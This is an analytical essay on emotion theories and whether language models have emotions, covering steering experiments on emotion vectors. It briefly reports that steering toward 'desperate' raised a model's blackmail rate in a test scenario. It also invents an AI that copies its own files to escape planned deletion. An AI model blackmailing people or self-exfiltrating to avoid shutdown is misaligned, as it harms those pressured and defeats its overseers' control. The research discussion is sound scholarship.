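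Research on rodents fits both positions. Barrett and Lida report that a trapped rodent may freeze, kick bedding at a threat or bite it, and that rodents use different circuits to defend themselves against a cat than against a rival rat. These findings are a problem for anyone who identifies fear with a single circuit. Adolphs can reply that all these responses protect the animal, which is why he prefers to define fear by function.

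In her 2015 list of misconceptions, Barrett had already rejected the separation between emotions and emotion concepts. She thinks that weeds, unlike trees, would not exist without a concept of them. Adolphs treats fear as more like a tree. The case of S.M. can't settle this, because a patient who can talk about fear may still be unable to use the concept to prepare her body. The two sides would first need to agree on what using a concept involves.

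### Is the "classical view" a caricature?

Barrett groups most of her opponents as defenders of the "classical view", in which each emotion has an essence. Critics say nobody believes in patterns as rigid as the ones she attacks. Barrett answers that her opponents allow variation but still expect each emotion to have a typical pattern.

There is good evidence that some theorists held this view. Barrett and Lida quote Magda Arnold, a founder of appraisal theory, who wrote in 1960 that each emotion has a pattern that "remains more or less constant". They also credit more recent appraisal researchers with studying variation, and by 2024 they were using the milder label "typological" for their opponents. The remaining disagreement is about the amount of variation and what explains it.

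The charge still has some force, because the category includes people who disagree about the claim Barrett criticizes. Birch notes that Scarantino, who defends basic emotions, argued in 2015 that one emotion could have several alternative neural mechanisms. Barrett's objection to Adolphs also depends partly on attributing to him the view that each emotion has a distinctive bodily profile, although he defines emotions by function.

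Critics have caricatured Barrett's theory too. She and Lida reject claims that it is purely cognitive, ignores other people, or reduces emotions to pleasantness and arousal.

### What could prove the theory wrong?

If anger can involve almost any feeling, action or brain activity, it is hard to see what could count against the theory. Barrett replies that the theory depends on the processes it proposes, and that if researchers can't verify those processes, it is false. But a process could occur even if researchers fail to verify it. Barrett and Lida also say that findings for and against the typological view are all consistent with their perspective, and that it predicts most of them. They mean this as a strength, but findings on either side give little support to a theory that fits both.

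Barrett makes the same charge against her opponents. When they can't find an emotion's essence, she says, they divide the emotion into finer types, blame cultural rules about showing it, or ask for better experiments. This is in some tension with her statement that evidence has largely disconfirmed the claim that an emotion coordinates a package of responses. Probably, particular claims have failed and researchers have kept the general approach by revising them, as happens in most sciences.

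Basic emotion theory and construction theory are both very flexible. Birch points out that basic emotion theorists can treat an emotion with no English name as a blend of basic ones. Construction theorists can explain why most cultures have a concept like fear by saying that people everywhere face similar dangers.

Some versions of Barrett's theory are easier to test. Her work with Miller predicts that activity in the limbic areas will come first when an animal meets a threat. Her idea that people differ in their repertoire of angers is also testable. Researchers could record people's bodies and behaviour during ordinary weeks in several countries, and have a program group the recordings without using any emotion words. If the same few groups appeared in every country and matched fear, anger and sadness, that would count against the theory. Construction theorists would need to say in advance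 how much similarity they could accept. Otherwise, they could explain any result by appealing to shared problems.

### How could anyone have a first fear?

In Barrett's theory, the brain constructs each instance of fear from past instances of fear. A child who has never been afraid has no such instances, so it seems she could never become afraid.

Barrett and Lida answer that children learn which events to group together from other people, especially through words. Suppose a dog barks at a two-year-old, she bursts into tears and her father says, "You're scared." She was already upset and trying to get away, so she has an event to remember. Later, when she has learned to group this event with thunder and the dark, her brain can use it to construct fear. The event didn't have to be fear for her at the time, just as a child can handle coins before she knows what money is.

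Children can begin learning a concept before they know the word for it. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* describes a baby who combines signals from her body and surroundings into a concept of hunger, and only later learns what to call it. Barrett and Lida cite evidence that children can learn new meanings for facial movements in as little as 12 minutes, but this shows only that children learn quickly, not that they learn to be afraid this way.

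This answers the charge of circularity for one child, but her father also had to learn the concept from someone. The concept might have developed gradually over many generations, as languages do, but people must then have had some reason to group those events before they had the concept. The reason could have been that the events involved similar dangers, distress and attempts to escape. However, the more the theory relies on these similarities, the closer it comes to Birch's version, in which emotion concepts pick out patterns that already existed.

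### Where the theory needs to change

Kurth's objections to labelling rest mostly on a misreading of the later theory, though they are fairer to the 2006 version. The same is true of Pober's worry that people could never be wrong about their own emotions. Barrett could answer both by distinguishing more clearly between a person's report, their awareness and their brain's categorization.

The claim that an observer's perspective can make an animal afraid needs to change. Barrett could drop it and change very little else in the theory, because she can explain how people perceive fear in a mouse without saying that they give the mouse any kind of fear. She would then face the question of whether the mouse's own brain can construct fear, but she could leave that open until researchers know more.

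Barrett also needs to better explain why a brain groups some events as fear and others as anger. Birch's proposed amendment is more promising than Pober's because it explains how a child could begin to learn these concepts, whereas Pober assumes the child is born with them. The dispute with Adolphs does not yet require changing the theory, because he and Barrett use "emotion" for different things, and each definition is useful for different experiments.

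## Emotion concepts inside a language model

Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-studied candidate for a system with rich emotion concepts but little affect. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that the model has internal representations of fear, anger and many other emotions, and that these influence what it writes. They did not find a lasting emotional state, and they do not claim that the model feels anything.

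A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record and change these numbers far more precisely than they can record and change activity in a human brain.

### Silencing what a model knows about emotions

Li, Su and colleagues (2023) had used this advantage in an earlier study of RoBERTa, a much simpler model that learned by filling in gaps in text. In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, they had the model judge whether Reddit comments expressed each of 27 emotions. Its accuracy ranged from 68% for realization to 96% for gratitude.

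Human volunteers rated 27 emotions on 14 attributes, such as how pleasant they are and which facial expressions go with them. Li and colleagues then looked for artificial neurons whose responses varied across the emotions in the same way as the ratings. When they set these neurons to zero, the model's accuracy fell more than when they set the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero.

Lindquist was a co-author, and the result supports part of her view, because it shows that a system can learn enough from language alone to infer people's emotions. It doesn't show whether language is enough for having emotions, and Li and colleagues write that their results can't show whether emotional feelings are rooted in language.

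### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words and made a vector, or direction in the model's activations, for each:

1. The model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word. Its instructions told it never to use the word itself or a direct synonym.
2. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
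3. For each emotion, they averaged the results for its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average across emotions.
4. They removed patterns that were also prominent when the model processed emotionally neutral dialogues.

As a made-up example, suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers. If they averaged (5, 2) for stories about fear and (3, 3) across all emotions, the vector for fear would be (2, −1). The researchers can measure how far the activations point in this direction when the model processes a new text. They can also steer the model towards fear by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations, or away from fear by subtracting it. Adding half the vector, for example, would turn (4, 4) into (5, 3.5).

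The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one prompt, a user says she feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

### Russell's map in the model

Sofroniew and colleagues next looked for the main components of variation among the 171 vectors. The first accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated at 0.81 with ratings of pleasure and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. The model's emotion concepts are therefore arranged roughly as on Russell's map.

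This is good evidence that the model has detailed knowledge of how emotions relate to one another, but weak evidence that it has core affect. Russell obtained almost the same map in 1980 by asking students to sort words, which they could do without feeling afraid or delighted. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by their result, and thought a much simpler representation of emotion words might show a similar structure.

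*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) largely confirmed the earlier claim about valence. Hollowell repeated the analysis on Google's Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Gemma's token embeddings, which don't yet reflect context, valence already correlated with human ratings at 0.48, compared with only 0.18 for arousal. Gemma had no training as an assistant, so a model doesn't need such training to acquire this geometry.

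*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports another replication, in two smaller models. The table gives the correlations with human ratings, with the best results for the smaller models.

| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | No higher than 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | No higher than 0.45 |

Valence replicates well, but arousal replicates less reliably. In the two smaller models, the arousal result depended heavily on which stories the researchers used. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated in Gemma 2 27B, because it formed a distinct second component only in later layers and with all 171 emotions. When he used random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

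### What steering changes

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors influence the model's choices, since a map could exist in the model without affecting anything it does. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

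For half of the activities, they then added an emotion vector at the words describing the activity. The "blissful" vector raised these activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously level with its rival would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering correlated strongly with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences beforehand (r = 0.85).

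So the vectors help cause the model's choices. But because the researchers steered the model as it processed the words for the activity, they may have changed how attractive the activity seemed rather than the state the model was in when it chose. In Russell's terms, this would be a change in perceived affective quality rather than core affect.

The vectors also affect misaligned behaviour. In a fictional scenario, steering an earlier version of the model towards "desperate" raised its blackmail rate from 22% to 72%.

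The effects may be smaller in other models and tasks. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested two small Qwen models on judging whether tweets were positive or negative. Removing the part of the activations along eight emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than equally large random changes did. On film reviews, the extra drop was under one point and not statistically reliable.

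Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors track kinds of situation, such as running out of options under pressure, rather than emotions. They would still look like emotion vectors because people describe such situations in emotional language. She cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which emotion readings on the tasks that models preferred were related to arousal (0.35 to 0.43) but only inconsistently to valence (−0.14 to 0.22). This suggests engagement more than pleasure.

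Peiris also describes an episode in which the "satisfied" vector became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof. She thinks this fits her account better, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. For a construction theorist, her two readings differ less than she implies, because knowledge about situations is part of an emotion concept.

### No sign of a lasting state

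The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and to what is likely to come next. While the model processes a user's message, they tend to reflect the user's emotion, and when it begins to reply, they reflect the emotional tone of the reply. Alice, by contrast, stays shaken for a while after the bear has gone, even if she is reading a cheerful book.

Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. The model used the same two sets whether the speakers were a human and an AI assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2". It therefore seems to apply its emotion concepts to the Assistant, the character it plays in conversation, in much the same way as to the user or a character in a story. The researchers couldn't rule out a special representation of the Assistant's emotions that their methods missed.

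The researchers also searched directly for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier to identify each character's emotion from the model's activations. In the training dialogues, characters openly expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. The classifier was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for random guessing among the 15 emotions. But when they applied it to ordinary documents, the passages it picked out most strongly had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

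Failing to find a lasting mood in the model doesn't prove that it has none, and some emotional context does carry forward. In one test, a user says that her marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. The "happy" vector was slightly more active in the "really good" version during the party description, and much more active just before the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves earlier emotional information when it needs it instead of maintaining a mood.

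They therefore present their results as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts that influence its behaviour, not that it feels emotions as people do. They note that it has no heartbeat or hormones, and they leave open whether it has conscious experience. They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour modelled on that of emotional people and driven by these representations. They also see some resemblance to the theory of constructed emotion, because the model learned its emotion concepts from culture and language rather than from inherited circuits.

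### Does an emotion concept reorganize anything?

Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up her decisions and makes her want to escape. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) regard these changes as part of the fear, not consequences of it. They accept that the model's interpretation of situations somewhat resembles appraisal. But they argue that its emotion representations only alter the output, as any other feature of the text would, without reorganizing how it processes information. They don't require a body, facial expressions or conscious feeling for emotion, and say they would accept that a language model has emotions if it showed sustained changes of this kind across several systems.

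They also object that a consistent vector for fear looks unlike human fear, which varies in the brain from one instance to the next. This objection is weaker, because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories and would look consistent even if the individual cases varied widely.

The main objection is better, but it rests partly on the claim that each pass through the network has a fixed structure. Only the sequence of calculations is fixed, and their results can vary. In a language model, "attention" calculates how much each earlier token should contribute to the current one. This calculation depends on the activations, so an emotion representation could in principle narrow attention.

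The evidence that this happens is weak. According to *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a small Llama model gave emotion-related words in a user's message 1.89 times as much attention as other words. But any careful reader would attend to those words, whether or not she felt any emotion. A better test would be to steer a model towards fear and check whether its attention narrows while it processes something unrelated.

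Steering a language model with negative emotions may slow its decisions. Peiris reports that it made Mythos Preview deliberate more before acting. But steering towards personality traits such as perfectionism did the same, so the effect isn't specific to emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not seem to have answered Goldenberg and Gross directly, but they anticipate part of the objection in their paper. They doubt that persistence is the right test for a model that can retrieve earlier information whenever it is relevant. This is a fair reply about persistence, but it doesn't show that the model's emotion representations change several kinds of processing at once.

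### Looking for affect instead of concepts

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, distinguishes knowing that something is good or bad from being in a pleasant or unpleasant state. He asks whether language models have anything that plays the causal role of such a state, regardless of whether they feel it. The first component of the emotion vectors could easily be knowledge of what is good or bad rather than such a state, since it distinguishes joy from grief no matter whom a story is about.

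Han and colleagues found a more promising candidate. They trained a small model to move through a maze by exchanging text messages, where one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty. A direction in the model's activations separated success from failure, and it also tracked whether the model was succeeding at unrelated tasks such as maths problems. Steering towards failure made models less confident, more likely to refuse requests and prone to loops of self-doubt, even if they had never been trained on the maze.

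This direction resembles core affect in one important respect, because it tracks how well things are going across different tasks. Williams replies that a calm chess player can track whether she is winning without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. The steering results also can't show that the state lasts on its own, since the experimenters were supplying it.

Pleasure and displeasure should also motivate action. Ren and colleagues asked models which of two conversations had made them "more happy / less sad", and separately let them end conversations. Models were more likely to end the kinds of conversation they rated lower, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others. This looks a little like avoidance, but Williams points out that the models may have learned to treat certain topics as inappropriate, which could explain both their ratings and why they ended conversations.

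Gilg and colleagues found a direction in one model's activations that tracked how much the model preferred each task. Changing the activations along that direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. They found no such effect in a larger model. Williams considers this study the best evidence so far for a common scale of value that guides choices, but people can compare options on such a scale without feeling good or bad.

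None of the experiments Williams assesses tested whether a candidate state biases judgments about unrelated things. Researchers often test this in animals by training them to approach one signal and avoid another, then presenting something in between. Animals in a bad state are more likely to treat the ambiguous signal as a warning. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by putting it through a run of failures, then asking it to interpret an ambiguous message on another subject. They would have to remove the failures from the text the model could look back at while leaving any internal state in place. Otherwise, a gloomy interpretation might only reflect what the model had just read.

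## Which theories would count such a system as partly emotional

Suppose a concept-rich, affect-poor system manages a company's records and reads that an engineer plans to delete it tonight. It represents the deletion as bad, works out what it could do, asks the engineer to wait and copies its own files to another server. It also writes, "I'm afraid." If it has nothing like core affect, is it even partly afraid?

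The case is invented because real language models fit the description only roughly. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that the strongest evidence about these models concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. But nobody has shown that the models lack affect. In an invented case, we can assume the system has no affect and then add components one at a time.

Barrett has publicly answered questions about what a machine would need to have feelings. Lindquist and Cunningham have each co-written a paper about AI that leaves open whether machines can have emotions. Most of the conclusions here are therefore inferences from each theory's conditions for an emotion.

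### Three meanings of "partly emotional"

"Partly emotional" could mean that the system has some of the ingredients of emotion. This may be a very weak claim, since a bag of flour contains an ingredient of bread but wouldn't usually be called partly bread.

Calling the system partly emotional could also mean that its states resemble emotions to some degree, as a stool with a low back resembles a chair. Or it could mean that the system can have some emotions but not others, such as regret but not terror.

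A theorist can accept one of these claims and reject the others. If an emotion requires all of its ingredients, a system could have most of them and still have no emotions.

The word "emotion" is ambiguous too. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* (2026), the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares it to "memory", which can mean the experience of remembering a holiday or a laptop's capacity to store information and use it later. She notes that Anthropic defined emotion by its function when it wrote about Claude's "functional emotions". She thinks Anthropic's findings suggest that something like emotion can exist without feelings, since there is no evidence that Claude has any. That follows if an emotion is anything that performs a certain function. Someone who thinks that emotions have to be felt would conclude from the same findings that a machine can perform part of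 that function without having emotions.

### Russell: a poor example of fear

The system has no core affect, whereas a person in a neutral state has core affect that can change when something happens to her, though she may not notice it while it is neutral. Russell defines core affect as a state of the nervous system that a person can feel, so on a strict reading no computer could have it. But he was writing about people, and he might accept a machine state that served the same function.

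The system seems to perceive affective quality, though only in the "cold" way Russell allows, because it represents its deletion as bad. But such a perception is an estimate of a change in core affect, and the system has no core affect to change. It can only estimate how deletion would make someone else feel, much as a person born without a sense of taste can learn from books that lemons are sour.

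Without core affect, the system can't have attributed affect, even if it identifies the threat accurately. It can't have empathy in Russell's sense either, because he defines empathy as attributed affect that comes from simulating another person's experience. The system could explain to Alice why she is still shaken without empathizing with her.

An emotional episode has looser requirements. The system has met a threat, perceived it as bad, judged what might happen and acted to prevent it, all of which belong to Russell's script for fear. It lacks the distress, the bodily changes and the feeling of urgency. Since Russell holds that no single component is necessary, an observer could reasonably count the episode as fear, though a poor example of it. His framework would equally allow another observer not to count it as fear.

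So Russell's theory allows the system to be partly emotional, in that its episode could resemble an emotion. This is a modest result, because it depends on how broadly the English word "fear" applies, and the episode would still be cold. The resemblance would also be closer for some emotions than for others. The system could come closer to Alice's calm worry about share prices, which is mostly thinking about the future, than to her terror of the bear.

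### Barrett: thoughts about fear, or not even that

In Barrett's conceptual act theory, the system has concepts but no affect to categorize with them. It can apply its concept of fear to the engineer's plan, but the result is a thought about fear, like a novelist's thoughts about a frightened character.

Under the conceptual act theory, a system with rich emotion concepts but little affect would barely count as emotional, because the concepts can't make up for the missing affect. The theory treats the two ingredients in a way that is closer to multiplying them than to averaging them. Suppose a system scores 0.9 out of 1 for its concept of fear and 0.1 for its affect, both invented numbers. Averaging them gives 0.5, which would make the system seem half emotional, while multiplying them gives only 0.09.

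The engineer might see fear in the system's message. On Barrett's 2006 view, there would then be fear from the engineer's perspective but not from the system's. The opposite case is an animal that feels good or bad but has no emotion concepts, a possibility that Birch raised.

Barrett's later theory, the theory of constructed emotion, gives less reason to count the system as partly emotional, because the system may lack emotion concepts altogether. In this theory, a concept of fear consists of predictions that prepare a body for action. The system has learned which events people call "fear", but it has never had to prepare a body for any of them. It has a detailed record of other people's concepts, but calling it concept-rich uses "concept" in a different sense from this theory.

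The system's predictions arguably guide its actions, since it copied its files, and this would give it more than dictionary knowledge of fear. But in the theory, such predictions serve to manage the body's resources, and the system has no bodily resources to manage.

Barrett has said something similar about machines. After her 2017 book came out, an interviewer asked her how she would build a robot that could pass for human. She said it would need a body or something like one, meaning several systems that it had to keep in balance, as animals do with water, salt and glucose. She left open whether the body had to be physical, and said it was necessary but not sufficient. An audience member then suggested that Amazon's Alexa might become such a machine if it had some kind of allostatic target, and she agreed, but only with a one-word answer.

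She also said that a brain needs only to have had a body at some point, because it can recreate the signals that the body once sent. Her example is phantom limb pain. It seems a stretch to say that language models qualify because people with bodies wrote the text they learned from. In phantom pain, a brain recreates signals from a limb it used to regulate, whereas a language model has only descriptions of what happened to people's bodies.

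Barrett and colleagues would probably reject the idea that the system has the mental half of an emotion without the bodily half, since they rejected van Heijst's similar split between emotions and feelings.

### Lindquist: better at other people's emotions

Lindquist names both language and affect as ingredients of emotion. The system has a great deal of language but no affect, so it is partly emotional in the sense that it has one of these ingredients, though it does not feel fear.

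Such a system has a better claim to perceive emotion in people, because it has the knowledge that Lindquist's patients with semantic dementia had lost. RoBERTa used knowledge of this kind in the study she co-wrote with Li and colleagues.

They called what the system did emotion inference, which may fall short of perception. Lindquist claims that a concept helps make a face look angry to someone. The system can work out that a comment is angry, but the comment may not seem angry to it. A system could also perceive emotions without having them.

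### Cunningham and the OCC model: good or bad for whom?

Cunningham focuses on how evaluations change over time. Suppose the system rates its situation at +0.5 while its work is going well, then at −0.3 when it reads about the deletion, and expects −0.9 by midnight. The word "fear" would suit this invented sequence. If the engineer then changed her mind and the rating rose to +0.2, "relief" would suit it better. The system could also reread its notes and revise its ratings, which is a fair imitation of iterative reprocessing.

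It is much less clear that the ratings are valence, because the system may only be estimating how good or bad a person would find the situation. If so, it tracks how a person's emotions would change without having those emotions itself, just as a sports commentator can follow a match without caring who wins.

The lack of a body is a smaller problem in Cunningham's model than in Barrett's theory, because evaluation in his model can start without one. But it is unclear whether such a system would count as partly emotional under his theory until he says what valence requires and whether an emotion can occur without any body at all.

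In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), Cunningham and three coauthors treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to something for practical reasons. They think people can decide which of these an AI should have without first settling whether it is conscious or can suffer. One of their examples is the Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Their argument therefore doesn't imply that AI systems have emotions.

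One distinction in the paper does bear on his theory of emotion. Leibo and colleagues write about agents that run for a long time, keep their state and remember past interactions, rather than the language models that power them. If emotions are paths, a long-running agent is the better candidate for having them, because it lasts long enough for things to get better or worse.

In the OCC model, fear requires displeasure. The system can detect the bad event and that it hasn't happened yet, but it isn't displeased. We can therefore use the model to work out which emotion the system would have if it had one. This helps a programmer make a character react believably without making the character afraid.

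### Can a judgement be an emotion?

Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, denies that every emotion requires a feeling. On that basis, and without trying to show that machines can feel, he rejects what he calls the naïve argument, that machines can't have emotions because emotions require feelings and machines can't feel.

Vaidya's main example is anger. He argues that a certain kind of judgement is what makes a state anger, and that a machine with general intelligence could make such a judgement. If the engineer had promised not to delete the system and then broke her promise, the system might judge that she had wronged it. Vaidya thinks that a machine could be angry but couldn't be in a rage, because rage requires a particular feeling. On his view, a machine could be partly emotional in the sense that it could have some emotions but not others.

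He supports it by pointing to emotion regulation. Suppose Alice is angry with the ranger who lured the bear onto the path. She breathes slowly until her pulse drops and the hot feeling fades, but she may still be angry. If so, neither a fast pulse nor the hot feeling is essential to anger.

A construction theorist can accept this example and reject the conclusion. Alice has calmed down, but she still has core affect, because a person always does. At most, her case shows that anger doesn't need one particular feeling or bodily state, not that it can occur in something that has never felt good or bad.

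Judgement also doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Years later, Alice may still judge that the ranger wronged her but no longer be angry about it. Vaidya uses "essential" to mean everything an emotion requires, so he needs some way to separate her anger from her later judgement. An obvious answer is that her anger makes her go over the event, avoid the ranger and want an apology. A machine's judgement might have effects like these, but then the machine would be doing more than judging.

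Vaidya's conclusion is also narrower than the title of his article suggests. He argues only that a machine made entirely of inorganic parts could in principle have an emotion such as anger. His machine has artificial general intelligence and access consciousness, which means roughly that information in it is available for reasoning, speech and controlling action. He contrasts his view with that of Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that language models in particular could have an emotional life and draw on the Stoic idea that emotions are judgements.

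### Adding a lasting signal of good and bad

The system could also have two internal quantities, one that rises when its work goes well and falls when it goes badly, and another that tracks how mobilized it is. Both would outlast the conversation that changed them and affect unrelated tasks. After a run of failures, for example, the system would take fewer chances and read an ambiguous message as bad news. This would partly supply what Goldenberg and Gross found missing in Claude, a change that reorganizes several kinds of processing.

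If Russell accepted these quantities as core affect, his verdict would change a lot. When the news about the deletion lowered the first quantity and the system attributed the drop to the engineer's plan, the system would meet all three conditions for attributed affect. It could also have some emotions without using a concept, because Russell allows that pleasure alone may count as a reasonable example of happiness, displeasure alone as sadness, and displeasure with high arousal as anxiety. To come close to fear or anger, the system would also need its appraisals and actions.

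Researchers have built simpler agents with signals of this kind. In *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (2024), a simulated agent's valence and arousal both come from calculations of free energy, roughly a measure of how badly the agent's model of the world fits what it senses. In one scenario the agent moves from a very unpleasant state, which the researchers call anger, to neutral valence. They found that valence alone couldn't describe this mood swing.

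The attribution of emotions to the agent relies on face validity, which means that the labels look right to a human reader. How these emotions affect the agent's learning and behaviour is left to future research. For Russell, core affect influences what people notice, remember and choose, so two numbers that describe an agent without influencing it wouldn't be core affect.

The conceptual act theory and Lindquist's theory would also come closer to counting the system as emotional, because it would now have both affect and concepts. If the system categorized the drop as fear, and this changed what it did next, it would meet the main conditions that Barrett set in 2006. It may still not qualify, because she traced core affect to changes inside the body, and these quantities have nothing to do with a body.

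Cunningham's theory would probably now count the system as partly emotional, since things would be going well or badly for the system itself and not just for a character in a text. But someone who thinks valence has to be felt could still disagree.

The new signal would matter least under the theory of constructed emotion, in which pleasantness and arousal summarize how the regulation of the body is going. In a machine with nothing to regulate, a signal of success would have no regulation to summarize.

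### Adding a budget

Next, suppose the system runs on limited supplies of electricity, memory and paid computing time, and stops permanently if any runs out. It has to predict how much of each supply a task will use, and using less of one often means using more of another.

Barrett explains allostasis to the public in much the same terms. She compares the brain to a company's finance office, which moves money between departments and spends some now in the hope of getting more back. A company that has overspent can take a large risk to recover or cut back and do very little. She describes a depressed brain as one that has kept spending until it is bankrupt.

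If the system had a budget of resources, it would be a serious candidate for emotion under Barrett's later theory, but only if its emotion concepts helped to manage that budget. It would not qualify if a separate program managed the resources while the language model wrote about fear. But suppose the system grouped the planned deletion with an earlier power failure and a lost backup because all three had called for the same shift in resources. If it used this grouping to prepare before the engineer acted, it would be using a concept in roughly Barrett's sense. She regards a body as necessary but not sufficient, so she could still say that something else was missing, but she would then have to say what it was.

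Current models already respond to budgets in a limited way. The Transmitter describes a case in which Claude's "desperate" pattern became active when the model recognized that it had used much of the computation allowed for a task. Its reasoning then turned to efficiency. This looks a little like regulation, but the limit applied to the task, and Claude didn't have to stay within it to keep existing.

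*Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026) presents a simulation closer to the modified system. Two agents control their bodily states and communicate through symbols, and through this interaction they come to share goals for their bodies and emotion concepts. The result suggests that regulation and shared concepts can develop together in a machine. But two agents could presumably learn a shared symbol for hunger in the same way, and hunger isn't usually considered an emotion, so the result isn't enough to show that the agents had fear or anger.

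The budget matters less in the other theories. In Russell's theory, the budget would give the system something to be upset about, but a state could count as core affect without it. In Cunningham's, it would strengthen the case that the evaluations were about the system's own good.

### Taking away the words

In the final case, the system loses its emotion words. It can no longer produce or recognize "fear", "afraid" or any synonym, but it keeps its other knowledge, the lasting signal and the budget.

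This would barely change Russell's verdict, because core affect, appraisal and action don't depend on words. It probably wouldn't matter to Cunningham either, except where the system used a word to redirect its later evaluations. The verdict under Barrett's later theory would also stay the same, provided the system could still group threats by how it needed to respond to them.

Lindquist's statements imply different answers about whether the system would still have emotions without words. If language is necessary for emotion, as she wrote in 2017, the system would lose its emotions along with the words. She and Frye now argue that words mainly help people acquire and use concepts. On that view, a system that had already learned its concepts could keep its emotions. Of all the changes, removing words best separates her stronger claim from the other theories.

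This change would be hard to make in a real language model, because the model learns its emotion concepts from words. Li and colleagues silenced neurons in RoBERTa that carried knowledge about emotions, so they removed more than vocabulary. The change might be easier to make in the simulated agents described in *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), which combine signals from their bodies and surroundings into emotion categories before they exchange symbols for them. A researcher could delete the symbols and test whether the categories still guided what the agents did.

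If the system also lost its emotion concepts, Barrett's theories and Russell's would have different implications. For Barrett, the system would have affect but no emotions. She has similarly said that almost everyone has affect but that people in some cultures don't have emotions. Russell could still count the system's response to the engineer as fear, and as a better example of fear than the original response, since it would now include distress.

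### The verdicts

The table gives the verdicts on the system before any additions. Barrett's remarks about machines support the verdict for the theory of constructed emotion, and Vaidya wrote directly about machines. The other verdicts are inferences.

| Theory | Missing condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Core affect, and therefore attributed affect | Partly emotional by resemblance: an observer could count the episode as a poor example of fear |
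| Barrett, conceptual act theory | Affect to categorize | Not emotional: it has thoughts about fear |
| Barrett, theory of constructed emotion | A body, or something like one, to regulate | Not emotional, and perhaps without emotion concepts |
| Lindquist | Affect | Has one ingredient but no emotions of its own; may perceive other people's |
| Cunningham | Possibly valence, and possibly a body | Undecided until he says what valence requires |
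| OCC model | Pleasure or displeasure about the situation | Not emotional, though it can identify the situation that goes with fear |
| Vaidya | General intelligence and access consciousness, if the system lacks them | If it has both, it could have anger but not rage |
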